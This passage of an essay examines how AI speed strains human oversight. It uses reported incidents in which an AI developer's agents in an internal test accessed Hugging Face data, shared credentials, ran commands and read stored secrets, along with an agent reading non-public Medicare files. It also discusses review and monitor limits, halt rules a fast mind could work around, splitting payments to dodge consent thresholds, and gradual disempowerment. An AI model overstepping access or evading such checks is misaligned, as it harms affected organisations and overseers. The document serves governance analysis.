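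Ordinary software work, such as the Bun port, can also produce more code than people can comfortably check. A 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose output of code changes about doubled. If reviewing took up 60% of a team's reviewers' working time before such an increase, it would need 120% afterwards, and the backlog would grow by a full day's work every five days. The reviewers could keep up only by spending less time on each change, leaving some unread or getting help.

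Delays can become serious even before reviewers run out of time. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and changes arriving at random, the average time from submission to the end of review is proportional to 1/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the fraction of the time the reviewer is busy. A 50% increase in the number of changes, enough to raise *u* from 60% to 90%, makes this time four times as long. Supervisors may therefore respond much more slowly when agents produce somewhat more work.

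### Speed or poor monitoring?

One way to tell whether harm resulted from the agents' speed or from their supervisors' mistakes or delay is to assume that a competent person could have responded within an hour of the first warning. If the harm happened within that hour, the agents were too fast for human intervention; otherwise, someone missed the warning, misjudged it or took too long to act.

| First warning | Harm that followed | Time between them | Could a one-hour response have prevented it? |
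|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alert on 27 June | Agents obtain Hugging Face's data | About 14 days | Possibly, if OpenAI had kept the tests stopped |
| First exposure of Hugging Face's data, had it set off an alarm | Agents share Hugging Face's credentials | 26 minutes | No |
| The same exposure | Agents run commands on a Hugging Face server | 11.5 hours | Probably |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July | Agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes | Probably |
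| None at Medicare's operator | Agent reads non-public files | None | No, because nobody received a warning |

In these incidents, the agents' speed alone clearly kept people from intervening only in the 26 minutes before the agents shared the credentials. Even then, an automatic rule like the one that paused trading for five seconds in 2010 could have cut off access. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the agents, which is enough time for human intruders to do a lot of damage too.

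If the agents had worked at a tenth of their actual speed and Hugging Face had still cut them off after 58 hours, they would have shared the first credentials but not yet run a command on a server. Their speed therefore probably made the attack worse. But a slower attack would have produced fewer signals per hour, and Hugging Face might have taken longer to notice it.

The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate partly because its agents were so fast and numerous that they produced more records than people could read. The company needed automated monitors, which it had not yet applied everywhere. Speed and numbers do not explain why OpenAI took four weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach after documenting it, since by then the company knew about the breach and only had to send an email.

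Published incidents may also be a misleading guide to how often supervisors are too slow. They leave out most agents that someone stopped within a minute and all break-ins that nobody noticed. The 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has told about incidents with its agents would be a better sample if the company published, for each one, when the agent acted, when someone noticed, when someone intervened and when the organisation was told.

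A controlled drill could measure the effect of speed more directly. A company could run the same simulated intrusion several times, some at full speed and some at a tenth of that speed, without telling its security staff which to expect. It could turn automatic monitoring on for some runs at each speed and off for others. If staff missed the slow intrusions as often as the fast ones with monitoring off, but caught both with it on, the lack of monitoring would be the main problem. If they caught only the slow ones even with monitoring on, the company would need automatic rules that could stop an agent before a person looked at the alert.

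## Political institutions in which some act faster than others

Some parts of government have always acted faster than others. A president can order an attack in an afternoon, while a legislature may take months to decide whether it supports the attack. Some of the slower parts have lost their influence, but parliaments still refuse budgets and courts still overrule presidents, which suggests that speed alone is not enough to give power.

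### The case for a quick executive

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a quick executive in *Federalist No. 70*, a March 1788 essay supporting the proposed American constitution. He wanted a single president instead of a council because, he wrote, one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group, and these qualities weaken as the group grows. He valued them partly because a country has to defend itself against foreign attack. But he wanted a large legislature, which he thought would be better at deliberating and winning public confidence.

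This division of labour works if most business can wait, but the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that less and less of it can. *Globalization and Exceptional Powers* links the "compression of space and time" in modern life to a decline of legislatures and a rise of executives in almost all advanced liberal countries. A government facing a currency crisis may need a policy before an assembly can debate one, so legislators pass broad laws that let ministers act alone. Scheuerman sees a similar danger for constitutions. Formal amendment is slow and involves the public, so time pressure favours less democratic ways of changing what a constitution means. *Time and the Separation of Powers* (Scheuerman 2024) examines the assumptions about time behind the original theories of divided government.

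The growth of emergency powers fits this argument, but speed is rarely the whole explanation. Under Germany's 1919 constitution, the president could issue emergency decrees with the force of law, and the Reichstag, or parliament, could cancel them by majority vote. Between 1930 and 1932, the number of laws the Reichstag passed each year fell from 98 to five, while the number of these decrees rose from five to more than 60. Yet the Reichstag could act quickly. In July 1930 it cancelled a decree within two days, but President Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the decree. After that, the parties could seldom form a majority for anything.

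Emergency powers can also outlast the need for speed. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 45 years later because his successors renewed it every year.

Other theorists make broader claims about speed. Unpredictable Patterns' *The Great Bifurcation of Time* summarises two of them. The French philosopher Paul Virilio treated speed as the defining quality of modernity and called the study of its logic "dromology". The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa distinguishes faster technology, faster social change and a faster pace of life, and argues that each drives the others. Judy Wajcman objects that digital technology also gives people more choice over how they use their time. Van Kersbergen's *SLOMODEMO proposal* says the theory of social acceleration lacks causal and empirical precision. That is a serious weakness here, because a general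 theory of acceleration can't show how much of a legislature's decline came from its slowness rather than from party loyalty or the growth of government.

### The 60-day clock

The *War Powers Resolution* (1973) is a good test of Scheuerman's claim, because Congress wrote it to regain influence over a faster president. Congress passed it over President Nixon's veto near the end of the Vietnam War. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours, and must then stop within 60 days unless Congress approves the war or extends the deadline. The president gets up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely. Congress could also end the fighting sooner by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president does not sign.

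Congress also set deadlines for itself. A committee has 15 days to report a concurrent resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote. The other chamber has the same deadlines, and settling any differences takes up to 12 more days. The whole process can take up to 48 days, although either chamber can vote to change its own timetable. Congress can act much faster when its members want to, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

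Presidents found ways to avoid the 60-day limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, they sent Congress 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, but only one cited the clause that starts the 60 days, and the operation it reported was already over. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule the executive with measures that are not sent to the president to sign. NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026) explains that members of Congress who want to stop a war now have to pass a resolution that the president can veto.

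The 60-day rule remains in the law, but the courts have not enforced it. Under the rule, 51 senators can end a war by refusing to approve it, but in practice opponents need 67 senators and two-thirds of the House to override a veto.

The 2026 war with Iran tested all of this. The dates and votes below come mainly from CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* and Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*.

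| Date (2026) | Days after notice | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | −2 | The war begins |
| 2 March | 0 | President Trump notifies Congress |
| 8 April | 37 | The two countries agree to a ceasefire |
| 30 April | 59 | The Senate rejects a sixth attempt to limit the war, 47–50 |
| 1 May | 60 | The deadline arrives |
| 23 June | 113 | Both chambers complete a concurrent resolution against the war |
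| 24 September | 206 | The Senate rejects another, 49–50 |
| 19 November | 262 | The Senate rejects another, 48–51 |

When the Iran war reached 60 days, politicians disagreed about whether the president needed Congress's approval to continue it. Rimmer (2026), in *Trump is supposed to get Congress’ approval when the Iran war hits 60 days*, reports that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, thought the ceasefire had paused the clock, which would have left the president 23 more days. Some senators thought he could add 30 days. Senator Adam Schiff argued that without an attack or an imminent threat, the law had never given him 60 days. Congress had by then left for a week's recess. The White House announced that the conflict had "terminated", according to Common Dreams' *'It Needs to End. Now'* (2026).

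CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports that the June resolution was the first of its kind on Iran to pass both chambers. Murray says Trump ignored it. Administrations of both parties have argued that this procedure is unconstitutional, so he already had a legal argument for ignoring it.

Speed explains how the war began better than it explains what followed. Because the president could start the war alone, Congress had to decide whether to stop it rather than whether to start it. That is a harder decision for members who don't want to seem to be abandoning troops. But the Senate voted on resolutions to stop the war six times in the first 60 days. They failed because most Republicans supported the president, and a Congress that could vote within an hour would probably have voted the same way. When a majority turned against the war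 in June, the president could ignore it because he didn't need anything from Congress that week.

By the end of the year the president needed Congress to renew government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December, and Republicans needed some Democratic votes in the Senate to pass it. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) describes a proposal to forbid spending on offensive operations against Iran until Congress authorised them. In exchange, Democrats would approve billions of dollars for new munitions. Senator Josh Hawley, who had voted against the November resolution, called the offer "pretty sensible", according to Republic World's *Democrats See New Leverage to Restrict Trump’s War in Iran*.

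The parties were still negotiating in early December, and the plan had weaknesses. Trump would have to sign it, and he already described the war as defensive. Senator Peter Welch pointed out that a president can move money within the Pentagon, as Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026) reports. Rosa DeLauro, a senior House Democrat, doubted that threatening a shutdown would help, because closing the government would not end the war. Letting all funding expire is a poor way for the slower side to exert pressure if it hurts that side's own supporters and the fighting continues.

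### Governors at the end of a long voyage

Distance once gave officials a head start like the one presidents get by acting alone. In the late eighteenth century, a ship took about six months to sail from London to India. A governor whose letter took London a month to consider waited 13 months for an answer, so he could complete about four exchanges in a five-year appointment. While he waited, he had to use his own judgement, or could claim he had to.

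Parliament tried to restrain these governors in 1784 with a law that condemned conquest in India and barred the governor-general from starting most wars without permission. Lord Wellesley, who took the post in 1798, nevertheless fought Mysore and the Marathas and annexed large territories. The East India Company's directors complained about the cost, and London replaced him in 1805, but Britain kept most of what he had taken.

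The Spanish crown expected its distant officials to use some discretion. A viceroy in Mexico who thought an order unwise could use a recognised legal formula to reply that he obeyed it but did not carry it out, and then send his objections to Spain. This could suspend the order for a year or more.

Spain kept control mainly by other means. The crown appointed the viceroys, usually from Spain and for limited terms, and decided whether they got another post. Judges in the colonies could write to the king directly, so he did not have to rely on the viceroy's account. At the end of his term, an official faced a public inquiry, the *residencia*, at which people he had governed could bring complaints. Some officials bribed the investigating judge, but those who wanted a career and a comfortable retirement in Spain had reasons to behave even when nobody could stop them immediately.

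Spain governed most of its mainland American empire in this way for roughly three centuries. Its control broke down after 1808, when Napoleon captured the Spanish royal family and put his brother on the throne. Colonists no longer agreed on who in Spain could appoint an official or give a lawful order, although ships were no slower than before.

Sandberg notes that an empire can cope with slow messages by giving local governors the power to respond quickly. But a governor with enough troops to put down a revolt may also have enough to start one. Septimius Severus took the Roman throne in 193 with an army from the Danube provinces. As emperor, he divided Syria into two provinces, which left each governor with fewer legions.

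Faster messages reduced governors' freedom but did not end it. By the 1870s the telegraph linked London and India, and London could answer the viceroy within a day. But in 1878 the viceroy, Lord Lytton, sent a mission towards Afghanistan after the cabinet had told him to wait. He had judged, correctly, that ministers would find it hard to back down once he had acted. The Afghans turned the mission back, and Britain went to war.

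### Nuclear warning times

A missile's flight time limits how long leaders have to decide on a response, and no assembly can extend it. Sandberg puts the flight time at 30 minutes from Moscow to Washington and five minutes from Islamabad to Delhi. If detecting a launch, checking the warning and passing on an order took ten minutes altogether, a leader in Washington would have 20 minutes to think and make calls, while a leader in Delhi would have no time to decide before impact.

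Institutions that must act quickly give up consultation first. The American president can order a nuclear launch without asking Congress or the cabinet, partly because Cold War planners thought there would be no time to ask. Shorter warnings also leave less time to find mistakes. In November 1979, a training program made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no missiles, but a check lasting several minutes would use up a five-minute warning. Sandberg describes a similar problem with drones. Faster equipment makes the human operator the slowest part of the system. Acting responsibly takes time, but the operator gets blamed for delays as well as for bad decisions.

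Short warning times do not always force hasty decisions. In March 2022, in a case close to the one that worries Sandberg, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan did not fire back, and India publicly admitted the accident two days later. A government can wait if an attack would not destroy its ability to respond, which is one reason nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines. It can also deliberate beforehand. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, and can take days over the wording.

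So how much speed harms deliberation depends on what a country loses by responding late. If its missiles are safe at sea, its leader can decide whether to retaliate after the five-minute flight is over, but if it would lose them unless it launched at once, even a wise and well-informed leader would have very little time to think.

### How slow institutions bind fast ones

Sandberg observes that the layers of a society change at different speeds, with constitutions at the bottom and laws, policies, social norms and fashions above them. Control fails if the layers lose contact. He suggests this may have contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial products. Slow institutions can still bind fast ones while the layers remain connected. In the cases where they succeeded, either the fast party needed something that only the slow one could give, or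 nothing could happen until the slow one agreed.

A slow institution can keep its influence over a faster one, even while inactive, if it controls money the faster one needs. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years from 1629, and he could issue orders much faster than Parliament could debate them. But in 1640 he needed money for a war against the Scots and had found no other source that was large enough, so he had to summon Parliament again.

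The American constitution uses the same principle by forbidding Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. If legislators do nothing, the money runs out. In 1973 Congress attached a ban on combat in Indochina to spending bills that Nixon needed, and American bombing of Cambodia stopped on 15 August, the date the ban had set. This worked better than the June 2026 resolution because it took away money the president could not replace. Cutting off funds can fail if there is another source of money. After Congress barred military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly funded the aid with profits from arms sales to Iran.

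Courts are a harder case, because judges have neither money nor troops to withhold. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that he had no authority to do so, and he returned the mills at once. He needed the judges to accept the seizure as legal, because the owners, the managers and his own officials all treated the ruling as final. Keeping the mills would have meant running them against the opposition of people whose cooperation he needed. A president whose officials were willing to ignore the courts would have needed the judges much less.

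A slow party is in the strongest position when its consent is required, because it can block a proposal by not answering. An amendment to the American constitution needs the approval of 38 of the 50 states, so 13 states can block one without holding a vote. But this protection works only if the rule takes effect without the fast side's help. In practice the president decides when the 60-day clock starts and whether it has stopped, although it looks like a rule that requires consent. The Reichstag's right to cancel decrees also gave it little protection, because a decree remained law until members acted and the president could send them home.

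A requirement for consent also restrains only those who need that consent. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, one deputy could block a measure and end the whole session. This made it very difficult for a king to seize power, but it also made it difficult to raise taxes or an army. Foreign governments added to the difficulty by bribing deputies to use their vetoes. Russia, Prussia and Austria could act faster and did not need the deputies' consent, and by 1795 they had divided the entire country between them.

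### Fast offices and ordinary minds

All of these fast and slow actors thought at human speed. A president acts faster than Congress because one person does not have to persuade 534 others. Any senator with the same briefing papers could understand a decision about as quickly as the president. The slow side therefore included people who could follow events, explain them to the rest and warn them in time. Biological humans dealing with a mind at *s* = 1,000 would have nobody on their own side who could keep up.

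In the historical cases, acting quickly also meant deliberating less, a trade-off that a fast mind would not have to make. Hamilton gave speed to the president and deliberation to the legislature because a group that consults widely takes longer. A president who acts within an hour has usually thought for less than an hour, so opponents have a decent chance of finding mistakes. During the 60-day war powers clock, a mind at *s* = 1,000 would have about 164 subjective years, enough to consider every objection and still act quickly.

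We can also learn little from historical examples about how dependence would change over time. Charles I looked for other sources of money for 11 years and did not find enough. At *s* = 1,000, he would have had 11,000 subjective years to look, although taxes would still have come in only as fast as harvests allowed. Human rulers and officials also shared the lifespans and many of the wants of the people they governed. Wellesley could ignore London for years, but he still expected to go home and wanted honours when he got there, while a fast mind might not want either.

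## Ways for slower humans to keep oversight and a voice

The parliaments and courts that restrained faster rulers had weeks or years to see what those rulers were doing and agree on a response. Sandberg expects two kinds of gap if those being overseen think much faster than their overseers. In a cybernetic gap, a process changes faster than its controllers can observe and correct it. For example, if fast software runs a city's electricity supply, engineers might learn of a fault only when the lights go out. In an ethical gap, the process changes faster than people can decide what it ought to do. The same software might have to choose which hospital loses power first when nobody has ever discussed the question.

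Better instruments and faster controllers can narrow a cybernetic gap but do little about an ethical gap, because people still need just as long to understand a new situation and argue about it. Sandberg warns of a policy vacuum, in which someone has to act before any policy exists. Poor observation also makes the ethical gap worse, because people can't sensibly decide what they want from a process until they know what it does.

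### How much a person can check

Suppose a hundred AI agents each write 100 tokens a second. At three-quarters of a word per token, they produce 450,000 words a minute. A person reads about 250, or one word in every 1,800. If the reader picks pages at random and the same fault appears on *n* pages, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/1,800)ⁿ.

This probability reaches one half when *n* is about 1,250. Sampling can therefore reveal a bad habit that the agents repeat all day, but it will almost certainly miss a password that one agent gives away once. For an even chance of catching a fault that appears on 100 pages, the agents' owner would need about 12 readers, rising to about 120 for a fault on ten pages and 900 for a fault on one. These figures assume that every reader would recognise the fault on seeing it.

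If a single fast mind writes at *s* times the pace of ordinary speech, six people could keep up with everything it writes at *s* = 10, and 600 could at *s* = 1,000. But each of the 600 would see only a small part of the text, so a plan spread over many pages might look harmless to all of them. At that speed, the mind would also have another 33 subjective hours in the two minutes a reader spends on one page.

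### Fast delegates

People could instead have a fast delegate read everything the hundred agents write, about 900 pages a minute, and send suspicious pages to a person. Suppose each of those pages takes a person two minutes to check. If the delegate wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pages, about nine arrive every minute, which is enough work for 18 people. One person could keep up only if the delegate flagged no more than one page in 1,800, and then the delegate would be making nearly all the judgements itself.

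This is a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests. Sandberg cites Bostrom's argument that the problem is doubly hard with AI, because people have to trust both the developers and the system they built. An AI delegate built by the same developer as the agents it watches may also share their faults. METR worried about this when it used AI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

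A delegate that acts on people's behalf also needs instructions. If its principal speaks to it once a day, a delegate at *s* = 10 works alone for ten subjective days at a time, much like an employee who reports every week or two, and ordinary management should be able to handle that. At *s* = 1,000, the delegate works alone for 2.7 subjective years, more than twice as long as a governor in India once waited for an answer from London. Its principal would have to choose it carefully, give it general aims and judge it by results, as voters do with a politician, but unlike voters might need another delegate to find out what the results were.

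Governments could use delegates to speed up their own work. Sandberg thinks this suits routine decisions with clear rules, such as checking whether an applicant qualifies for a licence. He warns that it could lead to "algocracy", in which algorithms make decisions opaquely and with little legitimacy. He also fears that officials would favour whatever the fast routines could handle. An office that settled benefit claims in seconds might stop asking whether the benefits were fair, because answering that question would still take months.

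Forethought suggests building and testing AI tools for weighing evidence, making deals and advising decision-makers before rapid change begins. It also suggests starting early on the design of institutions for new problems, such as legal claims to resources in space. This would help with the ethical gap by letting people do some of the slow arguing while they still had time. They could also learn an AI delegate's habits while its mistakes did little harm, though they would have less reason to trust a much more capable successor, however well the earlier delegate had behaved.

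### Halts fixed in advance

An automatic halt, like the five-second trading pause of 2010, can act at machine speed. Sandberg says its trigger must be both necessary and sufficient for the danger it is meant to stop. Suppose a rule tried to prevent file theft by cutting off an AI system whenever its outgoing internet traffic doubled. It would halt harmless backups, so the trigger is not sufficient, and it would miss the theft of one small file, so the trigger is not necessary.

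People can also prepare their responses in advance. Bostrom classifies take-offs, or transitions to very powerful AI, as slow, medium or fast according to how much time they leave for human decisions. Sandberg explains that a medium take-off might be too quick for careful deliberation but still allow "cached" actions, which people have prepared and can start at once. A government could decide now which data centres it would disconnect in an emergency, who would give the order and who would take over if that person was asleep.

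False alarms become a serious problem at high speeds. Suppose a halt rule produces one false alarm per subjective year, and a person needs a calendar day to investigate before restarting the mind. At *s* = 10, the mind runs for about 36 days between false alarms and loses less than 3% of its time. At *s* = 1,000, it runs for less than nine hours and then waits for 24, so it is halted almost three-quarters of the time. Its owner could nearly quadruple its output by removing the rule, or, less drastically, the staff could start approving restarts without investigating.

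People who write halt rules also have to revise them as the fast side learns. If they update a rule once a year, a mind at *s* = 10 has ten subjective years to find a way around it, and a mind at *s* = 1,000 has a thousand. The halt itself must also work. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that US congressman Ted Lieu asked Amodei in September 2026 to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents "now and in the future".

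### Speed limits and waiting periods

A government could try to limit how fast minds run. A legal cap of *s* = 10 would give people a better chance to respond in time. It would do much less to limit total output, because a company could run a hundred capped minds in parallel and match the throughput of one mind at *s* = 1,000.

A waiting period limits how fast minds improve. It could forbid developers from using a new model to build its successor for some number of days, so that people had time to study it. If people alone would need *T* days to get from one model to the next, AI help makes the whole project *g* times faster and the waiting period is *W* days, then the interval between models is

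*T*/*g* + *W*.

The table uses *T* = 120. For minds at *s* = 10 and *s* = 1,000, it assumes that 5% of the human project is delays that thinking can't shorten. By Amdahl's law, *g* is then about 7 and 20, respectively.

| AI help | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles overall pace | 60 days | 74 days | 120 days | 150 days |
| Minds at *s* = 10 | 17 days | 31 days | 77 days | 107 days |
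| Minds at *s* = 1,000 | 6 days | 20 days | 66 days | 96 days |

A waiting period works almost as well against the fastest minds as against slower ones, because it runs in calendar time. With a 60-day wait, going from *s* = 10 to *s* = 1,000 shortens the interval only from 77 days to 66. The table assumes the newest model does all of the AI's share of the work, so the intervals would be shorter if older models kept working during the wait. The rule also doesn't limit how much better each model is than the last.

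The main difficulty is getting everyone to obey. A developer that secretly ignored a 90-day wait could gain up to 90 days on its rivals with every AI model, or almost a year over four models. The temptation grows with speed, since 90 days is about two and a half subjective years at *s* = 10 and nearly 250 at *s* = 1,000. Sandberg describes a theoretical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. The teams tend to build unsafe AI, and knowing their rivals' progress increases the risk. Inspectors who check a speed limit might therefore do better to report only whether each developer complies and keep its progress confidential.

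Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* warns that developers might come to believe they must "rush or fall behind". It notes that the need for more computing power has so far moderated races between AI companies, partly because companies sometimes have to wait for it. If AI systems could improve their successors through better software alone, this need would slow developers less, just when they most needed something to slow them.

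Some researchers argue that going faster is usually safer. Faster, Please's *AI acceleration* summarises a model by Aschenbrenner and Trammell in which faster progress reduces the total time a civilisation spends in dangerous stages of development. Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Sandberg uses, helps explain when this is true. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, lasts as long as a situation does, so ending the situation sooner reduces it. A transition risk comes from making a change, and more preparation reduces it. The danger of losing control of a new kind of mind seems to be mostly a transition risk. But waiting leaves people exposed to every other danger, including diseases that AI might help to cure.

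### The pacing proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) linked to the letter and called on companies to improve their most capable models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of disobedient agents could do.

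Amodei thinks similar proposals made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

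Embedded evaluators read at human speed, so they could not follow most of what a company's agents did. But they could learn what its employees knew and tell others sooner. An evaluator at OpenAI might have warned the Australian government about the Medicare break-in weeks before the company did.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to accept evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in an internal test.

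The wider agreements met more resistance. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) address this problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government help. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily because passing laws takes time.

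On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for a law that would include speed limits on AI systems improving AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Earlier that month, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Based on the figures in the table's first row, a 60-day wait would roughly cancel that gain, while a 14-day wait would cancel less than a quarter of it.

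Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to The Straits Times, the company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This suggests developers can use extra time well, although we can't tell from the total how many problems were serious.

Critics attacked the November plan from opposite sides. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who asked who would control the regulators and argued that complicated rules favour large companies with many lawyers. It also points out that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the plan's audits lacked a clear way to make companies act on them, and adds that AI companies had not given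 evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Some lawmakers wanted to go much further. Congressman Ro Khanna had called in September for a ban on self-improving AI, with criminal penalties for developers whose systems break the law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build such systems first. The same objection applies to a waiting period that only some countries enforce, but a short wait would set those countries back much less than a ban would.

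### Actions that need human consent

People could let fast minds think at any speed but require a human signature for certain actions. If silence counts as refusal, as it does for amendments to the American constitution, the requirement holds however fast those minds work. By contrast, a right to object within 30 days protects only people who notice in time.

The difficulty is the number of requests. Suppose a mind makes one important decision per subjective day, and a person needs ten minutes to consider each. At *s* = 10, the requests take 100 minutes a day, which one reviewer can handle. At *s* = 1,000, they take 167 hours a day, which would occupy about 21 people full time. One reviewer working eight hours would have 29 seconds for each request and would probably approve nearly everything.

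At high speeds, lawmakers therefore have to reserve consent for a few kinds of action. Sandberg's discussion of lost opportunities suggests choosing actions that nobody can reverse, such as using up a scarce resource or publishing dangerous information. People usually understand a situation better later, so a quick choice does most harm when it can't be undone. A mind could be free to rearrange its own files but need permission to publish the design of a virus. The lawmakers would also have to stop it from splitting one large action into many small ones. If every payment above $10,000 needed a signature, a mind at *s* = 1,000 could make thousands of smaller payments in a morning.

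A signature gives people little protection if they don't understand what they are signing. They might ask a fast delegate to explain it, but they would then need a reason to trust the delegate. With only a few requests to sign each week, they would have time for several independent explanations and a few days of argument.

### Faster people and faster institutions

No known drug or training makes a person think even twice as fast in general, so for the foreseeable future a person could become much faster only by becoming an emulation. Sandberg leaves faster humans out of his discussion of governance and refers readers to Hanson.

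An emulated volunteer could meet other fast minds on equal terms, but people would still have to trust the volunteer. Sandberg suggests that people and organisations have a "change budget", the amount of change they can absorb in a given time without losing their identity. A legislator running continuously at *s* = 1,000 might use up that budget before the next election. The legislator could instead live at human speed and speed up only in a crisis. An hour at *s* = 1,000 would give about six subjective weeks to study the problem, and voters would probably still recognise the legislator as the same person afterwards.

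Institutions can become faster even if the people in them do not, because much of their delay comes from waiting for meetings, notice periods and recesses. Suppose a law takes 180 days from proposal to vote, of which ten are spent on drafting and debate. If parliament cut the other 170 days to eight, the law would take 18 days, a tenfold speedup. That might be enough to keep up with minds at *s* = 10. A thousandfold speedup would leave a little over four hours for the whole process, which is less than the debate alone requires.

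Some of that waiting also has a purpose. A consultation period gives people who weren't involved in drafting a proposal time to hear about it and object. A parliament that learned to act in 18 days might oversee fast minds better but give its citizens less of a voice.

### Gradual disempowerment

All these measures assume that people will keep enough power to impose them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this power even if no AI system ever attacked anyone or tried to take over. This is perhaps the strongest pessimistic case, because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI ability or a conspiracy among machines.

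Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has some reason to educate them and keep them content. That reason weakens, as *The Intelligence Curse* also argues, if AI systems do the work and the government can live on taxes from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers often depend less on the public.

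Competition would push firms and states to reduce human oversight. A firm that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to firms that did not, and a state that relied on human officials might fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. Kulveit and colleagues think people might become much richer while losing influence, which would make the loss easy to overlook. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems would use those resources more profitably.

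Speed strengthens this argument but is not essential to it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the work of AI systems to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. They also worry that harmful ideas could spread and improve faster than societies learn to resist them. But AI workers that thought at human speed could still replace taxpayers and soldiers if they were cheap enough. Holding every AI system to *s* = 1 would therefore not prevent gradual disempowerment, and a waiting period would only postpone it.

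Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed they were losing influence might still be unable to stop it, because losses in one area weaken their defences in others. For example, companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and advertising to influence the government and public opinion that might have restrained them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

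The answer is less convincing if the change takes decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Voters who still had most of their power could interrupt that progress, perhaps after a frightening accident or a rise in unemployment. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will take time to spread through the economy, so humans may remain necessary for a good while. People would then have more time to protect their position, but they would need to recognise the danger while employers still needed them.

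The comparison with oil states also offers some hope. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found large oil fields in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the money. This suggests that political rights people win while a state depends on them can survive when it depends on them less. But Norway still needed people to staff its army and draft its laws, and a state with fast AI might not.
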